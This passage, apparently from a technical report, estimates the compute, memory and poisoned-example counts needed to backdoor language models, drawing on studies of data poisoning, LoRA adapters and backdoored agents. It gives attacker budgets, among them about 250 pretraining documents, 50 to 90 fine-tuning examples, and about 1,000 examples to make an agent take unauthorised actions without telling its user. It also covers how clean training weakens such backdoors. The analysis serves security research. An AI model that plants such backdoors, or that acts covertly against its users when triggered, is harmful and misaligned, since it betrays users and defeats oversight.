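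Generation takes more time per FLOP than training, because a model writes one token at a time and uses little of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unless it writes many answers at once. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model to generate 54,236 answers in 6.4 GPU-hours on the A100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU. At that rate, writing 10,000 rejected answers would take about 1.2 hours. Their DPO run on 10,000 pairs took 2.0 hours, so generation would add about 60% to the time, although it needs only an eighth as many FLOP as the training.

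Selecting answers can take more compute than writing them. Yao and colleagues used other language models to grade their 54,236 answers, which took another 6.8 hours, and kept 1,871. Training on those took 0.6 hours. An attacker who already knows which answer to reward wouldn't need such selection for the poisoned examples, though a publisher might want it for the clean ones.

Running SFT before DPO also adds compute. Rafailov and colleagues start from an SFT model if one is available, and otherwise fine-tune on the chosen answers first. In the standard job, one pass over the chosen answers adds 6·N·L per pair, which brings the total to 9.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 3.7 times the compute of SFT alone. If the model also has to write the rejected answers, the total is 9.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and the ratio is 4. Someone who starts from a model that already follows instructions, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, can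 often skip the SFT stage.

### DPO beside reinforcement learning

Rafailov and colleagues proposed DPO as a simpler, less compute-intensive alternative to reinforcement learning. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm for learning from human feedback, scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to earn higher scores. It also trains a second model, the critic, to predict those scores. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic and instead compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt.

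In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) count 8N FLOP per token for GRPO, which is also what plain DPO uses. They count 14N for PPO because the critic adds its own forward and backward pass. They do not count generation separately. Adding 2N for generation gives 16N for PPO and 10N for GRPO, which is the GRPO figure Shen and colleagues used.

| Method | FLOP per token | Answers per prompt | FLOP per prompt |
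|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6N | 1 | 6·N·L |
| DPO, with answers supplied | 8N | 2 | 16·N·L |
| PPO, with generation | 16N | 1 | 16·N·L |
| GRPO, with generation | 10N | 8 (for example) | 80·N·L |

By this count, a single PPO answer takes as much compute as a whole DPO pair. PPO also requires training a reward model and using it to score each answer. Scoring adds another 2·N·L per answer if the reward model is as large as the main one. The compute GRPO needs depends mostly on how many answers it generates per prompt.

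The time spent generating and scoring widens the gap in practice. Yao and colleagues also ran REINFORCE++, a reinforcement learning method that, like GRPO, has no critic. On 10,000 prompts it took 4.0 A100-hours for training and 2.5 for scoring, more than three times as long as their DPO run.

### Measured training times

For the same experiments, Yao and colleagues report 1.5 A100-hours for SFT on 10,000 chosen answers and 2.0 for DPO on 10,000 pairs. The ratio is 1.33, much smaller than 8/3. Both runs made one pass through data from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Both trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (7.24 billion parameters) with the same learning rate and an effective batch size of 16.

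Model size cannot explain the gap, since it affects both counts equally. Both runs trained low-rank adapters instead of the full model, but this should have widened the difference, because adapters raise the expected ratio to about 3. Short rejected answers would not be enough to explain the gap either. Even in full fine-tuning, the ratio would fall to 1.33 only if the sequences with the rejected answers had no tokens. Sequence lengths could explain more if the SFT run had used more padding or a higher length limit, but Yao and colleagues give no sequence length for training.

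Start-up time accounts for a little of the gap. Yao and colleagues trained with KTO, a method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad, on two datasets. Training took 0.6 hours for 1,871 answers and 3.8 hours for 20,000. If the answers in the two datasets were about equally long, these times imply a fixed start-up time of roughly 0.27 hours per run. Subtracting that from the SFT and DPO times raises the ratio of DPO time to SFT time only to 1.4.

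A more likely explanation is that the GPU worked faster during DPO. For a count of 8/3 to fit a time ratio of 1.33, the GPU would have to perform twice as many FLOP per second as in SFT, or slightly more with adapters. Some speedup is plausible because the software handled two records at a time, which meant two sequences in SFT but four in DPO, and GPUs generally use more of their capacity on larger batches.

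However, the reported times are too coarse to be conclusive. Yao and colleagues report the same 2.0 hours for ORPO and SimPO as for DPO, although neither method uses a reference model. The measurements in *SimPO* suggest that those runs should have taken about 1.6 hours. Either something other than arithmetic limited the speed, or the reported times are approximate.

*Enhanced Vision-Language Models for Diverse Sensor Understanding* (Chung, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports both FLOP and hours for SFT, DPO and its own reference-free preference method. Each method trained models to answer questions about thermal, depth and X-ray images, using 3,600 question-and-answer items and identical hardware. Both preference methods used three rejected answers per item instead of the usual one.

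| Training | FLOP (10¹⁵) | Ratio to SFT | Hours | Ratio to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 223.6 | 1 | 1.83 | 1 |
| DPO | 1,275.3 | 5.7 | 7.58 | 4.1 |
| Reference-free method | 898.4 | 4.0 | 5.02 | 2.7 |

With one chosen and three rejected answers, the reference-free method should take four times as much compute as SFT, and it did. Plain DPO should take 4 × 8/6, or 5.3, times as much as SFT in full fine-tuning, and about 6 times as much when training adapters. Chung and colleagues trained adapters and got a ratio of 5.7. They label this row "SFT + DPO", but a separate SFT run would raise the expected ratio to at least 6.3, so the row probably covers DPO alone.

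The ratios in hours are again lower than the ratios in FLOP. Dividing FLOP by time gives about 34 × 10¹² FLOP per second for SFT and 47 × 10¹² for DPO, so the hardware ran nearly 40% faster during DPO. This supports the same explanation for the times Yao and colleagues report, although their figures would require a larger difference in speed.

If FLOP and hours both scale with the number of answers, these results suggest that ordinary DPO, with two answers instead of four, would take roughly 2.9 times the FLOP of SFT and 2.1 times the hours. Multiplying a measured SFT time by 8/3 may therefore overestimate how long DPO will take, especially if the SFT run used small batches.

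Cho and colleagues timed several versions of DPO but did not report a time for SFT. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, three epochs of standard DPO on 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs took 6 hours 10 minutes on four RTX 3090s, which are consumer GPUs. Adding the supervised loss on the chosen answer increased this to 6 hours 12 minutes, and two other changes to the loss did not affect the time. The choice of version hardly affects training time because all of them need the same passes through the same two models.

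## How low-rank adapters change the budget: a third less arithmetic, far less memory

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the compute for the standard job by about a third, from 2.5 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. It reduces memory use by a much larger fraction. Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 128 gigabytes, not counting activations. A typical adapter reduces this to about 17 gigabytes, and compressing the frozen weights as well reduces it to below 5.

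LoRA freezes the original weights and trains an adapter, a set of small matrices that work alongside them. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study of when adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning, writes the modified weight matrix as

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

The original matrix W turns P numbers into M numbers. A shrinks the same P numbers to a much shorter list of r numbers, and B expands that list to M numbers. Whoever runs the training chooses r, which is called the rank. The constant α scales the adapter's contribution. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training changes B.

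A rank-r adapter for a P by M matrix has r × (P + M) parameters, while the matrix itself has P × M. At rank 16, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix. Adapters on every matrix in the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B have about 2.6 million parameters per unit of rank, so at rank 16 they total about 42 million, or 0.5% of the model. Thinking Machines Lab also puts an adapter on the output table, and counts about 3 million parameters at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256.

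At two bytes per parameter, the rank-16 adapter takes about 84 megabytes, while the full model takes 16 gigabytes. Their small size makes adapters easy to share, and attackers can spread backdoors through them.

### Why the saving stops near a third

In full fine-tuning, half of the backward pass computes gradients for the weights and half computes gradients for each layer's inputs. Freezing the weights lets the software skip only the first half. An adapter in the bottom layer affects the loss only through the 31 layers above it, so computing its gradient still requires the input gradients for all of those layers.

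With N for the original parameters and N_A for the adapter's, the cost per token is:

| Calculation | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, original weights | 2N | 2N |
| Backward pass, gradients for inputs | 2N | 2N |
| Backward pass, gradients for original weights | 2N | 0 |
| Adapter, forward and backward | 0 | 6·N_A |
| Total | 6N | 4N + 6·N_A |

Training a rank-16 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model takes 32 billion FLOP per token for the original weights and 0.25 billion for the adapter's weights, compared with 48 billion for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab derives the same ratio, slightly more than two-thirds, by counting the operations on a single square matrix.

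Higher ranks reduce the saving. At rank 256, where Thinking Machines Lab counts 0.70 billion adapter parameters, LoRA takes about 75% of the compute of full fine-tuning. The saving disappears when the adapter has a third as many parameters as the model, which for Llama-3.1-8B happens at a rank of around 1,000. Full activation recomputation also reduces the saving, because the extra forward pass adds 2N to both methods. LoRA then takes roughly 6N against 8N for full fine-tuning, a saving of only a quarter.

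Some published estimates of the saving are much larger. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) put LoRA at a third of the compute of full fine-tuning. They count the forward pass through the whole model but only the adapter's share of the backward pass, which leaves out the 2N FLOP for carrying gradients through the frozen weights. The same paper acknowledges this work elsewhere, noting that ordinary training of layer 16 in a 32-layer model needs a backward pass through 16 layers. The omission understates the advantage of CASAL, their method for training models to admit ignorance. They calculate that CASAL is about 30 times as compute-efficient as LoRA, and including the missing work would raise that to more than 60.

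*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes the missing term. It compares methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, and its running times offer a rough check. Methods that needed only forward passes took close to 4 hours on one GPU, and those that also needed gradients took close to 9. LoRA's forward and backward passes together should take twice as long as the forward pass alone, so the measured ratio of about 2.25 is roughly as expected. If the backward pass took as little compute as Yang and colleagues assume, the two times would have been nearly equal.

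### Training a single word

The compute saving barely grows even when almost nothing is trainable. In *TrojFM*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors by training only one word's entry in the model's embedding table. In Llama-3-8B, that entry is 4,096 numbers per token in the word. They still report a compute saving of only about 35%, because the gradient has to pass back through the entire model to reach the embedding, which comes before the first layer.

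Even 35% seems slightly too high. In their formula, the attention part of the backward pass takes 4L²d operations per layer in full training but only 2L²d when just the embedding is trainable, where L is the sequence length and d is the model's width. The two counts should be equal, because these operations involve no weights and both sides of each multiplication depend on the embedding, so the gradient has to pass back through both in either case.

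Another term inflates the compute estimate for full training. It calculates the compute for the optimiser's updates by multiplying the number of parameters in a layer by the sequence length, when multiplying by the number of layers would make more sense. With both terms corrected, the formula gives a saving of about 33% for Llama-3-8B at 512 tokens, in line with the simple rule.

A larger saving requires training only the upper layers, so that the backward pass can stop early. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (Ko, 2025) tested this on LLaMA2-7B using PaCA, which trains selected columns of the original matrices instead of adding new ones. Compared with PaCA on every layer, training the top three-quarters of the layers should take 12.5% less compute, and training the top half 25% less. The measured times fell by 13% and 29%.

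But the model also learned less when the backward pass stopped halfway. Training either all the layers or the top three-quarters raised its average score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 45.9 to 52.0. Training only the top half raised it to 47.1. Ko did not test whether stopping halfway would also weaken a backdoor.

### Long examples save less

Freezing weights doesn't reduce the work of comparing tokens in attention, which grows with sequence length. LoRA saves 16 billion FLOP per token at any length, minus the small amount of compute the adapter adds, so the saving is a smaller share of the total for longer sequences. Thinking Machines Lab notes that its two-thirds figure leaves out attention, which could matter for long contexts.

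The table applies the fuller formula to an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a rank-16 adapter. Compute is in billions of FLOP per token.

| Tokens per example | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA as a share of full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 48.4 | 32.7 | 67% |
| 4,096 | 51.2 | 35.5 | 69% |
| 16,384 | 60.9 | 45.1 | 74% |
| 65,536 | 99.5 | 83.8 | 84% |

### DPO with an adapter

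LoRA saves a smaller share of the compute in DPO than in SFT. Full fine-tuning with plain DPO takes 16·N·L FLOP per pair, including 4·N·L for the reference model's forward passes, where freezing weights saves nothing. LoRA halves the trained model's backward pass on the two answers from 8·N·L to 4·N·L, which cuts the total by a quarter, to 12·N·L.

SFT with LoRA takes 4·N·L FLOP per example, so DPO now takes three times as much compute as SFT instead of 8/3 times. The table gives the compute for one epoch of the standard job with a rank-16 adapter, in units of 10¹⁶ FLOP.

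| Method | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA's ratio to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Plain DPO | 6.6 | 5.0 | 3 |
| SimPO or ORPO | 4.9 | 3.3 | 2 |

Storing the reference model's scores helps more than it does in full fine-tuning, because the reference model accounts for a larger share of the compute. Over E epochs, DPO then takes 2 + 1/E times as much compute as SFT, or 2.5 times for two epochs and 2.33 times for three.

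LoRA also removes the need for a second copy of the model. The original weights stay frozen, so the network with its adapter switched off is the reference model. The software can run each answer through the same weights twice, once with the adapter and once without. This frees as much memory as storing the reference scores in advance, but saves no arithmetic.

If an earlier round of SFT produced its own adapter, the correct reference is the model with that adapter switched on. The software can either add the adapter's product BA into the original weights before DPO begins or keep a frozen copy of the adapter, which takes little memory.

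### Where the memory goes

Nie and colleagues count 16 bytes of memory per parameter for full fine-tuning in the most common arrangement: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser. The optimiser, usually Adam or its variant AdamW, keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages based on past gradients, at 4 bytes each.

With LoRA, only the adapter's parameters need all 16 bytes. A frozen weight takes 2 bytes because it has no gradient or optimiser data. QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights, stores each of them in 4 bits, or half a byte. The software converts them back to a more precise format for each multiplication, which adds some computation, so QLoRA saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

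| Training | Bytes per original parameter | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, with AdamW | 16 | 128 GB | 1,120 GB |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 2 | 17 GB | 143 GB |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 0.5 | 4.7 GB | 38 GB |

The last two rows include 16 bytes for each adapter parameter, or 0.7 gigabytes for the smaller model and 3.3 for the larger. Rank affects memory more than compute. At rank 256, the adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 11 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the compressed model.

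These figures leave out activations, on which LoRA saves little memory. The gradient of A depends on the same inputs that W received, so the software still has to store them. The activations for one 512-token example in an 8-billion-parameter model would take roughly the same 2.7 gigabytes as in full fine-tuning. 4-bit models also tend to take up more than half a byte per parameter, because the software stores scaling factors for the compressed weights and often leaves the vocabulary tables uncompressed.

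The difference in memory determines what hardware a weight publisher needs. An A100 GPU has up to 80 gigabytes. Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model would need at least 14 A100s for the weights, gradients and optimiser data alone, and Nie and colleagues say 16 are needed in practice. With QLoRA, the same model fits on one. An 8-billion-parameter model needs two A100s for full fine-tuning, but with LoRA and small batches it should fit on a consumer card with 24 gigabytes.

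### What one GPU achieved

Nie and colleagues planted backdoors in models as large as Llama-3-70B using a single A100. They write that training took less than 8 hours, whereas full fine-tuning would take a couple of days and at least 16 times the resources. But in their detailed results they list 8.4 hours for Llama-3-70B, 5.4 for Llama-2-70B and 2.1 for Llama-3-8B. They report no full fine-tuning run on these models, so the comparison is an estimate.

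Much of the memory saving came from compression. Without it, training one word's embedding in a 70-billion-parameter model still took 300 gigabytes, or at least four A100s. With so few trainable parameters, their number hardly mattered, because the frozen model and its activations still had to fit in memory.

Their timings also suggest that arithmetic wasn't the only constraint. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 needs almost nine times as many FLOP per token as the 8-billion-parameter version, but the training took only four times as long.

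They did compare their method with two earlier attacks that train every parameter, using BERT, a family of much smaller and older language models. Their method took 17–25% less time on a model with 110 million parameters and 9–26% less on one about three times that size. These savings are all less than a third, although the three attacks also differ in what they train the model to do.

The attack needed little compute but produced a limited kind of backdoor. Nie and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model gave the same output for all triggered inputs, whatever that output was. By this measure, the attack worked on 80–98% of triggered inputs in two text-classification tasks. An attacker who wants a particular behaviour needs more control, and the hardware figures for training one embedding don't show how much training that would take.

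### When fewer FLOP take more time

LoRA can run slower than full fine-tuning even though it needs a third less arithmetic. Ko timed both methods on an A100 for three models with 345 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using batches of four sequences, and LoRA was slower in every case. The table gives the combined time for one forward and one backward pass, in milliseconds.

| Model | Tokens per sequence | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Extra time with LoRA |
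|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium (345 million) | 512 | 64 | 93 | 47% |
| GPT2-medium (345 million) | 1,024 | 107 | 139 | 30% |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | 512 | 104 | 142 | 36% |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | 1,024 | 205 | 229 | 11% |
| GPT2-xl (1.5 billion) | 512 | 177 | 222 | 26% |
| GPT2-xl (1.5 billion) | 1,024 | 343 | 437 | 28% |

Ko attributes the slowdown to the many small operations LoRA adds, which run one after another, while a GPU works most efficiently on a few large ones. Most of the delay is in the forward pass, where LoRA saves no arithmetic to offset the added operations. The slowdown should be smaller for larger models, because each of their main operations takes longer while the overhead of launching a small one stays about the same.

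The timings somewhat understate LoRA's speed advantage because they exclude the optimiser's updates. In full fine-tuning, the optimiser reads and rewrites data for every parameter, while with LoRA it handles only the adapter.

Ko's experiments on LLaMA2-7B are closer in size to the standard job. They don't include full fine-tuning, but LoRA took 7 hours 17 minutes, while PaCA, which needs about the same arithmetic but adds no matrices, took 6 hours 4 minutes. The adapters therefore seem to have added about 20% to the running time. With the same overhead on the standard job, LoRA would take about 80% as long as full fine-tuning, not 67%.

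LoRA may also need more training steps to learn the same thing. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on logic problems that grew harder as it improved. To reach the same difficulty as full fine-tuning, a rank-8 adapter needed 1.56 times as many optimiser steps and a rank-64 adapter 1.13 times as many. Using the 4N + 6·N_A count, they found that the rank-8 adapter took 95% of the compute of full fine-tuning and the rank-64 adapter 85%, so most of the expected saving disappeared.

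Those ratios come from one run per method, and the settings may have put LoRA at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues used batches of 768 examples and the same learning rate for all three runs. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best with a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and that in some settings it handles large batches less well. A better-tuned adapter might have needed fewer extra steps.

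### When an adapter learns as well as full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab tested adapters of rank 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models, searching for the best learning rate in each condition. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA reached about the same loss as full fine-tuning in the same number of steps. Because LoRA needs about two-thirds of the compute per step, it also used less compute over the whole run in those conditions.

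The result depends on where the adapters go. Many earlier projects attached them only to the attention matrices, which hold a minority of the parameters in a model like Llama-3.1-8B. Thinking Machines Lab found that these adapters learned more slowly, and that raising the rank didn't make up for it. A rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices, the other large matrices in each layer, although both adapters had about 0.25 billion parameters.

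The adapter must also be large enough for the data. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier research that found language models can store about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that memorising a typical dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. The standard job's 512,000 tokens would therefore take at most about 512,000 bits to memorise. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, with about 3 million parameters, could store more than ten times that. The storage figure applies to very long training and doesn't measure how fast an adapter learns, but capacity is unlikely to limit an attacker with 1,000 examples.

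Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating these experiments with the company's training software, describes a partial replication. On a 3-billion-parameter model, a rank-1 adapter matched the progress of full fine-tuning and used much less memory. But that run used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A model has to absorb far less information per example in reinforcement learning than in SFT, so the result offers little support for the claim about SFT.

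Other research finds differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *LoFT* (Tastan) presents a modified LoRA that keeps the optimiser's running averages closer to those of full fine-tuning, and reports that it consistently outperforms standard LoRA-style methods. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ internally, and might also differ on inputs that the loss doesn't cover. A backdoor depends on the model's response to rare inputs, so a matching average loss on ordinary data is weak evidence that an adapter would learn one as readily as full fine-tuning.

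## How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

In fine-tuning experiments, 20 to 100 poisoned examples have been enough to plant simple backdoors, and the number needed barely rises with the amount of clean data. A more complicated behaviour took about 1,000 examples.

Many studies report the share of the data that is poisoned instead of the number of poisoned examples. An attacker who needs 50 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 must poison 5% of the data. In a dataset of 100,000, the attacker would need 5,000 examples if success depends on the share, but only 50 (0.05%) if it depends on the number. An experiment with only one dataset size can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the number and the share rise together.

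### Pretraining: 250 documents at every model size

In their largest test, Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models' training sets contained far more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

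The measure of success was the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, when the trigger was present. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The attack with 250 documents worked at every size even though their roughly 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

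The same team tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate versions. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the model needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in fewer batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of successive updates, so the number of examples would be only part of the explanation.

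### Fine-tuning: 50 to 90 examples

For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They varied the number of poisoned examples and the size of the dataset, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and ran each combination five times. For a given number of poisoned examples, a hundredfold increase in clean data hardly changed the attack success rate. GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples. The researchers could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

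The clearest figures come from a language-switching test on GPT-3.5-turbo, with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest. The evidence is thinnest for the largest dataset, where cost limited most measurements to a single run.

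In the Llama experiments, each dataset contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and refused harmful requests without the trigger, so the number of refusals grew with the number of poisoned examples. The results show that adding other clean data makes little difference, but they don't show that the poisoned examples would have worked equally well without those refusals.

### How slowly the number grows

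Souly and colleagues also used a computer search to find a simple formula for the attack success rate (ASR), given k poisoned examples in a dataset of n. For the language-switching test it found

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

Solving for k gives

$$k = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{\ln(n/2)}{\ln(1/\text{ASR})}\right)}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

The required number of poisoned examples, k, grows roughly as log log n, because the dataset size n is inside two logarithms. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the k needed for 80% success by only about 17%. For pretraining, the search found no dependence on dataset size.

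The formula is less reliable for the number of poisoned examples. For 80% success, it gives about 32 in a dataset of 1,000 and 37 in one of 100,000, well below the measured 50 to 90. Rounding could explain much of the gap, since a base of 0.94, which rounds to 0.9, would give 54 and 63. The formula for Llama can't give a success rate above 86%, although one model trained on 100 poisoned examples reached 96%.

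Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well. Small changes to the data, or to the mathematical operations the search may use, can produce a different equation. The measurements support a very weak dependence on dataset size between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, but they don't establish that a log-log law holds for much larger datasets.

### What the poisoned part costs to train

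If k is fixed, the compute spent on the poisoned examples in full supervised fine-tuning is

$$C_{\text{poison}} = 6 \cdot N \cdot k \cdot L \cdot E$$

This is the formula for a whole run with k in place of n, so it does not include the size of the dataset. The table uses k = 90, the top of the range for GPT-3.5-turbo, with 512-token examples and one epoch. Compute is in units of 10¹⁶ FLOP.

| Model | Examples in the dataset | Poisoned part | Whole run | Poisoned share of compute |
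|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1,000 | 0.22 | 2.5 | 9% |
| 8 billion parameters | 10,000 | 0.22 | 25 | 0.9% |
| 8 billion parameters | 100,000 | 0.22 | 246 | 0.09% |
| 70 billion parameters | 1,000 | 1.9 | 22 | 9% |
| 70 billion parameters | 100,000 | 1.9 | 2,150 | 0.09% |

The clean examples account for at least 91% of the compute in every row, so the compute a weight publisher needs depends mainly on how much clean training it takes to keep the model useful.

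Nobody has established how many clean examples that takes, but 1,000 may not be enough. Souly and colleagues tested the Llama model they had trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. Its score on an easy set of science questions fell from 95% to 75%, and its refusal rate on harmless questions that sounded harmful rose from 6% to 39%. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples scored only 50% on the science questions, so the poison was not the main cause. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the lack of multiple-choice questions in the training data, and suspect that better clean data would have prevented it.

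Even in pretraining, the poisoned documents take up a tiny share of the compute. For the 13-billion-parameter model, training on the 250 poisoned documents took about 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly a third more than the whole standard job. The full pretraining run took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 600,000 times as much as the poisoned documents.

### Learning rate and order

The learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed far more than dataset size did. Souly and colleagues kept the GPT-3.5-turbo dataset at 1,000 examples and varied the learning rate by a factor of 16. It took 20 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success at the highest rate and 90 at the lowest. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. On the standard job, 20 poisoned examples would take 2% of the compute and 90 would take 9%, so the difference hardly changes what a publisher pays. It matters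 more to a data contributor, who has to get the examples into the dataset and can't choose the learning rate.

In the Llama experiments, attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread randomly through the dataset. Poisoned examples at the start were mostly ineffective, because the clean examples that followed weakened the backdoor. Placing about 100 or more poisoned examples at the end worked, but not when the learning rate fell towards zero during training, as it does under many common schedules.

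One of these tests is evidence against a fixed number. When all the poisoned examples came at the end, the model needed more of them after training on 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, though they suggest that the earlier clean training makes the backdoor harder to learn. The finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters therefore applies when poisoned and clean examples are randomly mixed, as fine-tuning data usually are.

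### Training on clean data afterwards

Clean training after the attack can remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put the poisoned examples at the start of a long Llama training run, 100,000 further clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the Pythia experiments, the backdoor weakened only slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining.

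Much less data was enough when it targeted the behaviour directly. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. Their GPT-3.5-turbo models had learned the language-switching backdoor from 90 or 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000. After 100 corrective examples, the backdoor's success rate was below 30%, though not zero. For Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples reduced the rate almost to zero.

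This test favoured the defender because the corrective examples addressed the same behaviour as the backdoor. A defender who doesn't know that a backdoor exists may not include the right examples. The defender, not the attacker, uses the compute for this cleaning.

### Adapters and model size

An attacker who publishes an adapter can also succeed with few poisoned examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. The backdoor made the adapters label a hijacking attempt as harmless when the trigger was present. Lelle added different numbers of poisoned examples to the same 546 clean ones and used a rank-16 adapter on Qwen 2.5 models.

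| Poisoned examples | Attack success, 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 15 | 31% |
| 19 | 56% |
| 23 | 92% |
| 25 | 100% |

The figures for 10 and 25 examples come from single runs, and the others are averages of three. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed around 95% throughout, so an ordinary test of the classifier would not have revealed the backdoor.

The 23 poisoned examples needed for a reliable backdoor were about 4% of the data. Lelle used only one clean dataset, so we can't tell from the results whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. If it depends on the share, a dataset of 100,000 examples would need about 4,000 poisoned ones. Results from Souly and colleagues suggest the true figure would be far lower.

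Lelle's counts also leave out repetition. Souly and colleagues made a single pass through their data, but each of Lelle's runs made 200 updates on batches of 16, or about 5.6 passes. Training on the 23 poisoned examples therefore took as much compute as training on about 130 in a single pass.

The adapter's rank also affected the backdoor's success rate. With 25 poisoned examples, rank-8 adapters averaged 53% success, while rank-16 and rank-32 adapters reached 100%. Accuracy on clean inputs was 95–97% at all three ranks, so an adapter can be large enough for its stated task and still learn a backdoor less readily than a larger one. Success also depended on the base model. On Llama 3.2 1B, 25 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 71%, but one of the three runs reached only about 30%.

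The larger Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, needed fewer poisoned examples. The attack succeeded 58% of the time with five examples and was fully effective by 15. But each example took almost five times as many FLOP as on the smaller model, so training on 15 poisoned examples would take about three times as much compute as training the smaller model on 23.

Earlier studies had suggested that larger models are easier to poison. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge the sentiment of a text. A model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many such errors as one with 770 million. But Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that the largest model was the least affected in another of the 2023 paper's experiments. That experiment aimed to make models perform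 worse in general.

Bowen and colleagues tested 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained the models for five epochs on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Larger models generally learned more of the unwanted behaviour in two tests without a trigger, one on harmful requests and the other on political bias. A third test used a backdoor that made models write insecure code, and it showed a similar trend that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

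The backdoor trend after five epochs became significant only when Bowen and colleagues excluded Gemma-2, a series whose larger models tended to learn less in the other two tests. A trend that depends on leaving out a series after seeing its results is weak evidence for a general rule. The study also used only one dataset size, so it can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples mattered.

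### Harder behaviours need more examples

Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours: producing gibberish, changing language and answering requests the model would normally refuse. They did not establish whether more complex behaviours need more data, but two studies from 2026 suggest that they do.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) backdoored agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software. The backdoor made an agent take an extra, unauthorised action without telling the user. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered inputs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, and success became common only from about 1,000.

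The number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the work of Souly and colleagues. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs with the same data and almost the same final loss had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, so a publisher working near the threshold might need several runs.

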